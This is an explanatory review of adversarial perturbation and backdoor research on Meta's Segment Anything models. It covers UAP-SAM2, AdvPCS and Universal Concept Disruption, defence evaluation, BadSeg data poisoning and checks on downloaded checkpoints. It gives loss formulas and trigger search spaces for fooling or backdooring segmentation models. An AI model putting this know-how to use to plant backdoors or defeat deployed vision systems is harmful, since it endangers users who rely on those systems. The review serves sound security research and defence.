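The original SAM has no memory, so anything that damages a frame also damages its mask. SAM 2 stores information about the object from the prompted frame (usually the first) and several recent frames, so an attacker who alters only one frame also has to overcome that stored information.

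Zhou and colleagues added adversarial noise to one frame in the middle of a video, which hardly changed SAM 2's mask. When they damaged the stored features of earlier frames instead, the current mask became noticeably worse. In another test, they used DarkSAM to compute a perturbation on the first frame, then added it to all the later ones. The masks stayed fairly accurate even at a perturbation budget of 32/255.

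Memory can explain at most part of SAM 2's resistance, though. The researchers also ran DarkSAM's method against the smallest SAM 2 on single frames, where the memory is empty. With click prompts, the attack left an average mIoU of 61 per cent on single frames and 59 per cent on video. If memory were the main obstacle, the single frames should have been much easier to attack. SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data, which the researchers also mention, probably account for a good part of its resistance.

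### Turning the memory against the model

UAP-SAM2 is one perturbation for every frame of every video. To keep it from depending on a particular prompt, the training divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. The attack then combines three losses:

total = semantic confusion + feature shift + memory misalignment

Semantic confusion pushes the scores inside the object towards background, especially for pixels near the threshold. Feature shift moves the attacked frame's embedding away from the average embedding of several altered copies of the clean frame and towards the embeddings of frames from other videos. Memory misalignment makes the embeddings of neighbouring attacked frames less similar.

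The last loss uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point the same way. If two consecutive frames have the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4), their similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. If the attack turns the second into (−3, 4), the similarity is zero and the memory of one frame is a poor guide to the next. The mismatch grows over the video, and Zhou and colleagues call this an "avalanche effect". (The published formulas for feature shift and memory misalignment carry a minus sign that would reward the opposite if the attack minimised the total, so anyone rebuilding the attack should check the code.)

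The table shows the mIoU in per cent under a budget of 10/255, with clicks as prompts. Clean scores averaged above 76 per cent.

| Model | YouTube-VOS | DAVIS | MOSE | Video average | Still-image average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, tiny | 37.0 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 42.0 |
| SAM 2, small | 36.3 | 40.9 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| SAM 2.1, tiny | 42.5 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 49.0 | 39.2 |

The attack roughly halves SAM 2's score, a serious drop but much smaller than the one DarkSAM caused in the original SAM. The strongest older method in the comparison, a 2020 attack designed for image classifiers, reduced the tiny SAM 2's score on videos to 49.0 per cent. The new attack's loss functions lowered it by about 11 points more.

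The paper also states that UAP-SAM2 works consistently better on video than on still images, and cites this as evidence that the attack disrupts the model's memory. The SAM 2.1 row contradicts the claim that the attack is consistently better on video. So do the results for a version of the attack that computes a separate perturbation for each sample. At 8/255, that version did better on still images in five of six comparisons.

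The paper's results for box prompts probably reveal little about how well a user's box prompt would withstand an attack. The box and click columns seem to compare perturbations trained on boxes with perturbations trained on clicks, but to test both with clicks. UAD, a rival attack that uses no prompts in training, has identical scores in the two columns, which would be very unlikely if the test prompts differed.

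Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distractors are the Real Enemy* that memory can also preserve damage. They object that UAP-SAM2 compares only neighbouring frames, although SAM 2's memory accumulates a longer history of the object. Their attack looks for distractors, other things in the scene that SAM 2 could mistake for its target, such as a second dog. It runs a clean and an attacked copy of the video side by side and collects regions that resemble the target, appear in SAM 2's rejected masks or attract the decoder's attention. The perturbation then pushes the mask off the target and onto the most promising of these regions.

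In one version the attacker changes only the prompted frame, and Gebremedhin and colleagues report that the effects last throughout the video. This does not contradict the earlier first-frame test, because DarkSAM had barely damaged the first mask, leaving the memory little damage to pass on. Memory probably preserves the quality of the first mask in later frames, whether that quality is good or bad.

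When the attack covers the whole video, they report 4.4 times as much drift onto the wrong object as with the nearest rival attack, and 7.3 times as many false reports that the target had disappeared. These ratios don't measure how often the tracker failed. Drift may still be the worse failure in practice, because an empty mask at least signals a problem to the next program, while a neat outline of the wrong object does not.

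### One score that can hide every object

SAM 3 multiplies each candidate's score by the presence score, which makes the presence score a good target for an attacker. Suppose a photograph shows three buses with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the presence score for "bus" is 0.95. The final scores are about 0.86, 0.76 and 0.67, all above a threshold of 0.5. If an attacker lowers the presence score to 0.5, the final scores drop to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. SAM 3 then reports no buses, even though it has still located all three.

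An attacker can hide the buses by pushing their scores below the detection threshold, without making the model certain that they are absent. Lowering the threshold enough to recover them would also let in many false detections. Shykula, Kohut and colleagues found in *Calibrating Promptable Concept Segmentation via Paraphrase Consistency* that most of SAM 3's false detections score between 0.2 and 0.6, and that its scores are reliable only at the extremes even without an attack.

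SAM 3 has two safeguards for video that SAM 2 lacked. According to Carion and colleagues, its memory keeps only frames in which the object is confidently present, and the detector periodically replaces the tracker's masks with its own confident ones. Both should help after a brief disturbance, but both rely on confidence scores, so an attack that lowers the detector's confidence on every frame would leave the tracker without new corrections.

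### AdvPCS

AdvPCS (Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) is a universal perturbation trained against clicks, boxes and text at once, also with a budget of 10/255. The team overlaps with UAP-SAM2's.

At each step the attack looks for the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For text, a language model writes several phrases with nearly the same meaning, SAM 3 scores them, and the attack trains on the phrase with the highest score. For clicks, it compares points towards the left, centre and right of the object, and for boxes, it compares the ordinary box with copies enlarged by 15 and 30 per cent. The idea is that a perturbation that hides an object from the prompt to which SAM 3 gives the highest score will probably hide it from the others.

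The attack then lowers two kinds of score, the global one for presence and the local ones for individual candidates. It works on raw scores, before SAM 3 converts them into probabilities, and the loss for each is

loss = (raw score − τ)², where τ = log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6

A raw score of −4.6 corresponds to a probability of 1 per cent. A raw presence score of 3, a probability of about 95 per cent, gives a loss of (3 + 4.6)², or about 58. The loss falls to zero as the probability approaches 1 per cent. Local scores from box prompts count five times as much as the others because boxes proved harder to attack. A further term penalises differences between the three prompt types, so that the perturbation can't succeed by defeating only the easiest one.

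The remaining loss, which concerns memory, compares how SAM 3's stored features change from one frame to the next in the attacked video with how they change in the clean video. Suppose a stored feature goes from (2, 1) to (3, 1) in the clean video, a change of (1, 0). If it goes from (5, 4) to (4, 4) in the attacked video, the change is (−1, 0), which is in the opposite direction and is the best result for the attacker. The attack applies the same comparison to object pointers, short summaries that the tracker uses to recognise its target.

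Zhou and colleagues trained the video perturbations on 100 clips of 15 frames each from SA-Co, the dataset that Meta built for SAM 3. The perturbations reduced SAM 3's mIoU on SA-Co videos with text prompts from 68.48 to 0.00 per cent. The average across SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3 (a smaller model trained to imitate the series) fell from 70.24 to 4.61 per cent.

Clicks and boxes resisted better. The table shows mIoU on video in per cent, before and after the attack.

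| Prompt and dataset | SAM 3 | SAM 3.1 | EfficientSAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click, YouTube-VOS | 85.29 → 6.29 | 85.48 → 17.58 | 56.58 → 28.56 |
| Click, MOSE | 69.12 → 8.17 | 76.82 → 23.69 | 42.79 → 15.40 |
| Click, DAVIS | 69.73 → 7.89 | 81.59 → 39.13 | 51.55 → 30.69 |
| Box, YouTube-VOS | 88.28 → 39.62 | 87.86 → 52.93 | 57.51 → 19.25 |
| Box, MOSE | 75.15 → 25.20 | 82.73 → 43.20 | 39.74 → 13.37 |
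| Box, DAVIS | 88.14 → 41.13 | 88.90 → 61.14 | 53.88 → 23.77 |

The figures of 17.48 per cent on YouTube-VOS and 25.90 per cent on DAVIS are three-model averages for clicks, although the paper's prose presents them as results for text prompts. The paper tests text prompts only on SA-Co, where the perturbation was trained, and doesn't report whether the test videos were separate from the training ones. The score of zero therefore comes from conditions that favour the attacker, and it is unknown how text prompts would fare on unfamiliar footage.

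This also makes it hard to say that text is the weakest kind of prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that text depends more on high-level meaning, which is plausible, since a box gives the model the object's location and rough size. But the text results come from one dataset and the click and box results from three others. Running all three prompt types on the same held-out videos would show whether text is the weakest.

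The attacks also did much less damage to masks from box prompts in video than on still images. Under attack, SAM 3's masks scored an average of 35 per cent on the three video datasets and 5 per cent on single frames from the same datasets. This is consistent with memory protecting a mask, but the two tests used separately trained perturbations, and the video perturbation also had to disrupt the memory. SAM 3.1 scored higher than SAM 3 under attack in every row of the table. The paper doesn't explain why, but one difference worth investigating is that SAM 3.1 processes objects jointly.

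### How older attacks fare on SAM 3

Zhou and colleagues also adapted five earlier attacks into universal perturbations and trained them on SA-Co with the same settings. These are SAM 3's scores on video, with the click and box results averaged over YouTube-VOS, MOSE and DAVIS:

| Attack | Text, SA-Co | Clicks | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 74.7 | 83.9 |
| Attack-SAM | 53.1 | 71.3 | 81.1 |
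| DarkSAM | 56.2 | 70.5 | 82.7 |
| Region-level attack (Shen and colleagues) | 16.7 | 33.6 | 54.2 |
| UAD | 6.6 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 49.2 |
| AdvPCS | 0.0 | 7.5 | 35.3 |

Attack-SAM and DarkSAM, both built around the original SAM's masks, hardly affect performance on click and box prompts. UAP-SAM2 reduces performance on text prompts to 1.2 per cent, even though it was designed without knowledge of the presence score. AdvPCS could improve on that by only about one point, but its advantage is 13 points on clicks and 14 on boxes.

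An attacker may therefore not need to target the presence score. Zhou and colleagues chose it partly because SAM 3's confidence that the object was present fell along with mIoU under older attacks. But a badly corrupted embedding would lower both, so the correlation doesn't show which part of the model is easiest to attack.

### Universal Concept Disruption

Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, tested this more directly. Their attack, published in August, has a smaller budget of 8/255 and trains only on photographs paired with phrases for things they contain. It minimises

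loss = 0.5 × score + 0.15 × area + 0.5 × overlap − feature change

The score term covers the final scores of the ten strongest candidates, after SAM 3 multiplies them by the presence score. The area term shrinks the top three masks, and the overlap term reduces their Dice score with the masks from the clean photograph, so a candidate that keeps a high score may still end up with a useless mask. The last term rewards changes to the image features that all phrases share.

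Wang and colleagues measured the attack's effect with average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds every real object, fits its masks closely and ranks false detections low. Across five datasets, the attack lowered SAM 3's mask AP from 59.4 to 18.7. Two of the datasets also include prompts for absent objects. On those, the score from SAM 3's own benchmark, which multiplies mask quality by how well the model judges whether an object is present, fell from 50.3 to 20.5.

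They then varied which score the attack targeted:

| Target | Mask AP |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.4 |
| Presence score only | 57.3 |
| Candidates' own scores only | 37.5 |
| Product of the two | 18.7 |

Attacking the presence score alone barely worked, which is surprising because a low score can hide every object at once. This may be partly because the attack penalises a probability p, whose slope with respect to the raw score is p × (1 − p). The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the images in which SAM 3 is most confident that the concept is present contribute almost nothing to the gradient. AdvPCS avoids this by using raw scores. Repeating the presence-only test with raw scores would show whether the presence score is robust or the attack failed because it used probabilities.

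The strongest competing attack was the one Xia and colleagues designed for products built on the original SAM. It attacks the encoder and ignores concepts, yet it left a mask AP of 21.8, only three points higher than Wang and colleagues' attack did. Wang and colleagues also found that removing the feature term from their own attack weakened it more than removing any other term. The image encoder that SAM 3 uses for every phrase still seems to be the main weakness, as it was in the first SAM.

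The variety of the training phrases also mattered. Under attack, mask AP was 46.0 with one phrase per photograph, 37.2 with two and 18.7 with four. Shuffling the four phrases among the photographs, so that most no longer matched, gave 27.7, still a stronger attack than with two correct phrases. Halving the budget to 4/255 made the attack almost harmless, with a mask AP of 56.7, while doubling it to 16/255 reduced mask AP to 5.8.

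The perturbation also worked on SAM 3.1 without retraining, lowering mask AP from 45.8 to 13.7. SAM 3.1 kept about 30 per cent of its clean score and SAM 3 about 32 per cent, so the attack was at least as effective on the newer model. A company that upgrades to SAM 3.1 shouldn't expect it to resist perturbations made for SAM 3. Wang and colleagues call this a black-box test, but attacks transfer most easily between closely related models from the same developer, as these two are.

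### Two verdicts on UAP-SAM2

Wang and colleagues also ran UAP-SAM2 against SAM 3, where it lowered mask AP only from 59.4 to 56.8. In the AdvPCS experiments on still images, by contrast, the same attack lowered the average mIoU over all prompt types from 82 to 12 per cent.

The two experiments use different metrics, datasets and perturbation budgets (8/255 and 10/255), but the difference in the amount of training probably matters more. Wang and colleagues trained every attack on 100 photographs with two updates each, for a total of 200 updates. The AdvPCS experiments used 1,500 frames, one at a time, for 15 rounds, which comes to 22,500 updates at one per frame. UAP-SAM2 may need longer to train. If so, Wang and colleagues showed that their attack learns quickly, but not that it outperforms a fully trained UAP-SAM2.

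Neither paper compares AdvPCS with Universal Concept Disruption, so there is no basis yet for ranking them. A fair comparison would give both the same photographs and the same budget, then record the scores at several points until neither attack improves further.

### What happens after the attack stops

Wang and colleagues also tested whether perturbing early frames affects SAM 3's output on later, clean ones. They used 50 clips of 15 frames each, which gave 200 clip-phrase pairs, and added the perturbation trained on photographs to the first 1, 7 or 14 frames. They gave SAM 3 the phrase on the first frame and scored only the unperturbed frames.

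| Attacked frames | Clean frames scored | Mask AP without attack | Mask AP after attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 5.3 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.9 | 43.6 | 10.4 |

Some of the damage outlasts the attack, but SAM 3 recovers most of its performance. This recovery is expected from its design, because the detector searches every clean frame for the phrase again. SAM 2 has no such detector, which may be why Gebremedhin and colleagues could do lasting damage from a single frame.

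The larger drop after 14 attacked frames doesn't prove that longer attacks do more lasting harm, because the two tests score different frames. The 14-frame test scores only the frame immediately after the attack, whereas the one-frame test averages over 14 frames, most of them further from the attack. SAM 3 might recover at the same speed in both cases. Scoring the same final frame in both tests, with the same gap after the attack, would show whether longer attacks do more lasting harm. Wang and colleagues also don't report a video test with every frame attacked, which is the case AdvPCS covers.

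### Conditions the tests leave out

Both attacks on SAM 3 start from its public weights. Zhou and colleagues found that AdvPCS perturbations made for one model still did damage when applied to another, but all the models belonged to the SAM 3 family. Neither team attacked a model with an unrelated encoder or a live service whose model they couldn't inspect. The results apply most directly to products that run SAM 3 or a close copy of it.

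Even for those products, the laboratory conditions favor the attacker. Both teams resized their images to the model's input size, 1008 by 1008 pixels, so the perturbation lined up with the input pixel for pixel. If someone uploads an altered video to a website, the site may crop or rescale each frame first, which would blur a pattern whose effect depends on exact pixel values.

Most sites also compress video, which discards fine detail and may remove part of the perturbation. Neither paper tests this. The defence trials for AdvPCS used spatter and changes in colour saturation, which are quite different from compression. A simple test would be to save the attacked clips at several common compression settings, run SAM 3 on them and compare the scores with those of clean clips saved the same way.

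Camera capture is further still from these experiments, and a change of ten brightness levels may not survive it.

No independent replication of either attack seems to have appeared by early October 2026, though both are recent. The closest is Wang and colleagues' run of UAP-SAM2, which produced sharply different results from those of the team that designed it. Until another group repeats the AdvPCS experiments, preferably with text prompts on videos from outside SA-Co, its score of zero is best read as showing how badly SAM 3 can fail, not how often it would.

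## Judging defences and finding tampered models

The most direct defence against adversarial perturbations is to train the model on them. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training image and teaches the model to return the correct mask anyway. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

average over all images of [ max over d of loss(w, x + d, correct mask) ]

where x is an image and d is any change within the budget. Nobody can try every d, so developers usually run PGD to find a bad one. They have to repeat the attack at every training step, because a perturbation computed for earlier weights may no longer harm the current ones.

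This makes training slow. Ten-step PGD adds ten passes through the network to each ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The method also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Some faint patterns help a model find an edge, but an attacker can reverse them by changing pixel values by a few levels. A model that has learned to ignore these patterns is harder to fool but has less information to use on clean images.

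Even a version that needs less computation, which fine-tunes SAM on attacked photographs prepared in advance, can greatly reduce accuracy. *Robust SAM* reports that doing this with LoRA lowered SAM's mIoU for box prompts on clean photographs from the VOC dataset from 87.1 to 63.4 per cent, although it improved the masks from click prompts.

The word "adversarial" doesn't always refer to a defence. In *ASAM*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) present "adversarial tuning" as a way to improve SAM's performance, prompted by its weakness in specialised uses. Better ordinary performance isn't evidence that a model resists attacks. The method is now mainly of historical interest.

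### Robust SAM

*Robust SAM* tries to keep the benefit of training on attacked images while losing less accuracy on clean ones. It also predates SAM 3, but it is a good example for learning how to read a defence paper.

The researchers first built an attack that works on clicks and boxes at once. Each cell of SAM's embedding holds 256 numbers, one per channel. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how much the mask changed, once with a click and once with a box. The attack targets the channels that ranked in the top five for mask change with both prompts, and alters the photograph to push them towards the negative of their normal values.

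With a budget of 16/255, this attack succeeded on 76 per cent of SA-1B images for SAM and 37 per cent for SAM 2. An earlier attack designed for clicks succeeded on only 3 per cent for SAM. The gap looks so large partly because an attack counts as successful only if the click mask and the box mask both fall below an IoU of 0.5 with the originals, so one that ruined every click mask but no box masks would score zero.

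The defence changes only the encoder's last convolutional layers, which hold about 600,000 of the model's 94 million weights. It uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a layer as a set of patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Training adjusts the 512 strengths and leaves the patterns unchanged.

Suppose a layer responds to two patterns with strengths of 3 and 1. A clean photograph contains the patterns in amounts of 2 and 1, so the layer outputs 6 and 1. An attack raises the second amount to 5, which changes the output to 6 and 5. If training lowers the second strength to 0.2, the attacked photograph gives 6 and 1 again, but the clean one now gives 6 and 0.2, because the layer suppresses part of the genuine signal along with the attack.

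The researchers trained on attacked photographs from the VOC dataset. The table shows mIoU in per cent, before and after the defence.

| Dataset | Clean, click | Clean, box | Click attack | Box attack | Cross-prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5 → 71.3 | 87.1 → 80.9 | 29.5 → 50.8 | 16.9 → 39.5 | 6.4 → 35.0 |
| COCO | 38.1 → 54.8 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 26.9 → 47.1 | 11.7 → 37.2 | 5.9 → 29.6 |
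| SA-1B | 32.0 → 28.7 | 94.0 → 74.0 | 23.7 → 52.2 | 17.2 → 41.5 | 8.1 → 36.0 |
| DAVIS | not reported | not reported | 30.1 → 52.7 | 18.3 → 40.2 | 7.5 → 37.9 |

Every score under attack rises by at least 20 points, more than the 15 per cent improvement claimed in the abstract of *Robust SAM*. But scores under the cross-prompt attack are still below 40 per cent, which is too low for most uses.

On clean images, click masks improved a great deal on VOC and COCO, probably because the model learned from VOC that a click usually means the whole object. This has little to do with robustness, but it may explain part of the gain under attack on those two datasets. It can't explain the gain under attack on SA-1B, where both clean scores fell.

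Masks from box prompts got worse on every dataset. The paper's text gives the 6-point loss on VOC as its example, but the loss on SA-1B was 20 points. The other fine-tuning methods compared did even worse. With the LoRA version, the score on SA-1B boxes fell to 58 per cent, although it beat Robust SAM there under both the click attack and the box attack.

Whether the defence is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. If we average the click and box columns for SA-1B, the defence lowers the score by about 12 points on a clean image and raises it by 28 on one under the cross-prompt attack. On that basis, it improves the average score only if attackers have altered at least 29 per cent of the images. (This assumes that the attacked scores also average the two prompts, which the paper doesn't specify.) A team that fears one disastrous failure more than many rough outlines would set the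 threshold lower.

### Attacking the defence

The larger doubt about Robust SAM is whether the researchers attacked the defended model. They describe a fixed set of attacked images, some for training and the rest for testing, and the main results include no attack recomputed on the defended model. Oddly, a rival method that retrains both encoder and decoder scored 4 per cent with clicks and 9 per cent with boxes on clean SA-1B images, but between 12 and 24 per cent on attacked ones. An attack aimed at the rival method should have lowered its score, so the perturbations were probably made for the original SAM.

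If the attacks in a results table were made without taking the defence into account, the table shows how well the defended model resists attackers who don't know about the defence. Such attackers exist, but a company that publishes the defended weights, or sells a device from which someone can extract them, also has to worry about adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. It compares the final adaptive attack to the last run on held-out test data, so a developer who changes the defence afterwards needs a new attack.

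For Robust SAM, the obvious adaptive attack is to run the cross-prompt attack again with the 512 new values in place. The gradient would then favour whichever patterns were still strong after training. Without running this experiment, we can't know whether the attack would do almost as much damage as before or the defence would hold up well.

Testing a defence only with known attacks is risky because their designers tuned them to known defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the images that fool the model. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest ten before the model receives the picture. Changing a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack. But a change from 100 to 106 reaches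 the model as a change to 110. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out of the gradient calculation and attack the model behind it. The paper calls resisting attacks that aren't adapted to the defence "necessary but not sufficient".

The score should also use the most damaging attack on each image. If one attack ruins the masks in half the photographs and a second ruins those in the other half, the model has a 50 per cent success rate against each attack, but zero against an attacker who picks the more effective one for each photograph.

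Even researchers who try adaptive attacks often try weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, all of which had already undergone an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) qualifies that conclusion. It introduces a program that searches for an attack to suit each defence. On 24 defences, the program roughly matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of fixed attacks, and for ten of them it found between 3 and 51 per cent more successful adversarial images. A search like this is a sensible minimum test for a defence, though it can only combine attack components that its designers thought of. All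 this work predates SAM, and a tester would have to adapt the program to masks and prompts.

### Trials on SAM 3

Zhou and colleagues tested two defences on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 against AdvPCS, the universal attack on SAM 3. The unmodified attack defeated both defences, so the question of whether an adaptive attack could defeat them did not arise.

The first defence, which they call "data pre-processing", corrupted the frames with spatter, which imitates drops on a lens, and with changes in colour saturation. As the severity rose from zero to five, mIoU on clean frames fell from about 70 to 40 per cent, while mIoU on attacked frames stayed below 15 per cent. A useful pre-processing step would remove the perturbation and keep the picture. These corruptions damaged the picture, and there was little reason to expect them to remove the perturbation. Compression, smoothing or a network trained to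 remove adversarial noise would have been a fairer test.

The second measure was pruning, which sets a chosen share of a model's weights to zero in the hope of removing those the attack depends on. At a pruning ratio of 0.6, mIoU on clean DAVIS videos fell from about 70 to below 5 per cent, while mIoU under attack stayed close to zero. Pruning this heavily could not have worked as a defence, because the model could hardly segment even clean videos. Milder pruning could have worked, but it gave little protection.

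The trials therefore rule out two crude measures. Zhou and colleagues didn't try adversarial training or any other method that trains the model on the attack, so SAM 3 may still be defensible.

Wang and colleagues, who designed Universal Concept Disruption, tested more plausible remedies: combining the answers to several prompts, fine-tuning the model's output layers, and filtering the results over time. They found these insufficient to restore robust segmentation "without cost", so partial recovery with some drawbacks may still be possible. The first two are probably weak because they leave the corrupted embedding in place.

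A convincing defence of SAM 3 would need adversarially trained weights, scores on clean images for click, box and text prompts, and a new attack computed on the finished model. It would also need a test on absent concepts, because a model could appear to resist attacks on its presence score by reporting every concept as present.

### How a backdoor gets in

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small mark in the image. The attacks discussed so far changed only the image.

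An attacker can tamper with a company's model without access to its computers by contributing photographs to a dataset that the company will use for fine-tuning. Most of the photographs are normal, but some show a faint circle on a car, and their masks leave the car out. The model learns ordinary segmentation from the normal examples and learns from the others to leave out cars with the circle.

The other way is to hand over a finished model. The attacker fine-tunes a public SAM, hides the backdoor and uploads the checkpoint (the file of trained weights) under a plausible name. The attacker then controls the whole training process. Users may download such copies because someone else has already done the specialist training or made the file smaller. *BadSAM* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration, on camouflaged objects, that customised versions of SAM can contain hidden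 malicious behaviour.

Accuracy tests miss a well-made backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger. A poisoned model can outline every car in 10,000 ordinary street scenes and still fail to outline any car with the sticker that triggers the backdoor.

### BadSeg

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, present BadSeg, a method for planting backdoors in segmentation models. (They are not the team behind Attack-SAM.) They worked mainly with models that give every pixel in a road scene a class, and tested four kinds of error:

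- a car becomes a person
- a car becomes road, and so disappears
- empty road becomes a car
- pavement becomes road

An attacker can make the backdoor harder to notice by having it affect only the car that carries the trigger, or by requiring a second condition, such as the car being red.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's model, so BadSeg trains a substitute on similar data and uses it to choose the number of triggers and their shape, size, position and strength. It also uses the substitute to find pairs of classes that it already represents similarly, since these are easier to confuse.

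On the driving dataset BDD100K, the four attacks relabelled between 91 and 98 per cent of the targeted pixels as intended. In the disappearing-car attack, for example, 94 per cent of car pixels were labelled as road. These attacks poisoned 20 per cent of the training images, which is a lot for an outsider to slip in. With 5 per cent poisoned, the success rates were still between 85 and 93 per cent across all the attack types. Zhang and colleagues report no results for poisoning rates below 5 per cent.

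The attack's success rate at making an object disappear fell from 94 to 70 per cent when the trigger was at a random place outside the car, and trains, which are rare in the data, almost never disappeared. Zhang and colleagues describe how someone could print the trigger and stick it on a parked vehicle, but they do not report trying this.

SAM returns masks without classes, so the researchers had to redefine the errors. The trigger now distorts the mask, erases it or creates one where there is no object (injection). They tested this on the tiny version of SAM 2 with LabPicsV1, a set of 2,187 photographs, mostly of materials in transparent vessels and many of them taken in chemistry laboratories. The success rates were 91.3 per cent for distortion, 90.8 for erasure and 91.7 for injection.

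This is good evidence that someone can plant a backdoor in a fine-tuned SAM 2, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the road models. Zhang and colleagues say that the poisoned SAM still works well on clean images, but they give no score for this, or for a clean model shown the same triggers. The clean-model control matters, particularly for the distortion attack, because a visible mark on a glass flask might distort the mask even without a backdoor. The results also do not cover SAM 3, where an attacker might try to tie a backdoor to a phrase as well as to a mark.

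The team tested six defences, all on road-scene models. The table shows how well each worked against the backdoor that makes a model label cars as road. Without any defence, this backdoor succeeded on 94.3 per cent of pixels. AUC measures how well a detector separates poisoned images from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Defence | Idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train further on clean images | 52.9% success with a tenth of the clean data |
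| Pruning | Remove the least active channels | 93.4% success with a tenth removed |
| ABL | Find poisoned training images by their unusual loss, then retrain | 77.5% success |
| STRIP | Add disturbances and look for answers that stay too stable | AUC 0.50 |
| TeCo | Compare the effects of 15 kinds of corruption | AUC 0.61 |
| Beatrix | Look for unusual statistics inside the network | AUC 0.50 to 0.51 |

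Fine-tuning helped most. The attack's success rate was 90.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the clean data, 62.0 per cent with 5 per cent and 52.9 per cent with 10 per cent, the largest share tested. The rate was still falling at that point, so a team with plenty of trusted images might get it lower.

The detectors' failure is harder to interpret because they were built for image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues adapted them in fairly simple ways. Beatrix, for example, needs one class per image, so they used whichever class covered the most pixels, which in a street scene is often the road. A detector designed for masks could do better, but these results don't identify an existing detector that someone defending a checkpoint could use today.

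### Checking a downloaded checkpoint

The easiest check is to confirm where the file came from. A team can download the weights from the developer's own page and compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the hash matches the one the developer published, nobody has altered the file since the developer computed it. A match doesn't rule out a fault or backdoor that was already there, and for a stranger's fine-tuned copy it shows only that the team has the file the stranger uploaded. Opening a file in some older checkpoint formats can also run hidden code, so a format that stores only numbers is safer.

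For a fine-tuned copy, the team can subtract the official weights from the new ones to see which parts changed. If the description mentions only a new decoder but the encoder has also changed, the change needs an explanation. This check catches careless tampering and false descriptions, but not a backdoor in the part that was supposed to change.

An accuracy test is still worth running if the team has a trustworthy score to compare with. In the BadSeg experiments, poisoning barely changed the score of ConvNeXt-T, a newer network, on clean images (63.1 per cent, against 63.2 without poisoning). But it lowered the score of PSPNet, an older network, from 58.9 per cent to between 49.1 and 57.8, depending on the attack. A normal score therefore rules out only backdoors that noticeably reduce accuracy.

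Teams that do their own fine-tuning can inspect the data, which may be their strongest check. If 5 per cent of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one. If 0.5 per cent are poisoned, the chance falls to 39 per cent. The reviewer then has to notice the poisoned image, which is easy when a whole car is missing from the mask and difficult when an edge is slightly wrong. Teams can also run the official SAM on the whole dataset and review the images where its masks differ most from the supplied ones.

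If the data isn't available, the team can search for the trigger. A simple search adds marks to ordinary photographs and checks whether the masks change. BadSeg's list for attacks on objects has four shapes, six sizes, three positions, five quantities and seven strengths, or 2,520 combinations. A computer could try them all on a few dozen images. The team should also run the official model on the same marked images as a control. This search would probably find a trigger from that list, but an attacker can use any pattern, and it will miss a backdoor that also requires a red car unless the photographs include red cars.

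A more ambitious search uses gradients to compute the smallest mark that ruins the masks in many photographs. With SAM this will nearly always find something, because universal perturbations work on untampered models too. The mark's size is useful when compared with the size found for the official model. If a patch 20 pixels wide erases objects in the downloaded copy, and it takes one 150 pixels wide to do the same in the official model (both figures are invented), the copy is suspect. If the sizes are similar, the search has found SAM's ordinary weakness, but the copy could still have a backdoor whose trigger the search missed.

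## Testing whether a model recognises people or exposes its training images

A matching hash shows that a checkpoint is the one Meta released, but it doesn't show what the model has learned about people. A model trained on millions of photographs might be able to match a face with a name. It might also reveal whether a particular photograph was in its training data, or retain details of it.

The experiments below date from 2022 to early 2025, before SAM 3.

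### Nine faces and one name

The face test by Jankowski and colleagues used LangSAM, a tool that adds text prompts to the original SAM. The researchers chose eight women and eight men from CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. They arranged randomly drawn photographs of nine different celebrities in a three-by-three grid, entered one celebrity's full name and recorded which faces the tool selected. They used a grid because the tool might have selected a single face whatever the name. They also rearranged the faces in each grid five times and repeated the test to check whether a face's position affected the result.

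The researchers scored each face as a separate yes-or-no decision. Precision is the share of the selected faces that belong to the named person, and recall is the share of the named person's faces that the tool selected. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the right person appears once in each of 100 grids, and the tool selects 200 faces, 60 of them correctly. Precision is then 30 per cent, recall is 60 per cent and F1 is 40 per cent.

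The results varied widely between names:

| Name | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % | Faces selected per grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Burrell | 34.3 | 80.6 | 48.1 | 2.3 |
| Prince William | 32.5 | 68.0 | 43.9 | 2.1 |
| Britney Spears | 23.2 | 96.6 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
| Madonna | 11.2 | 99.7 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
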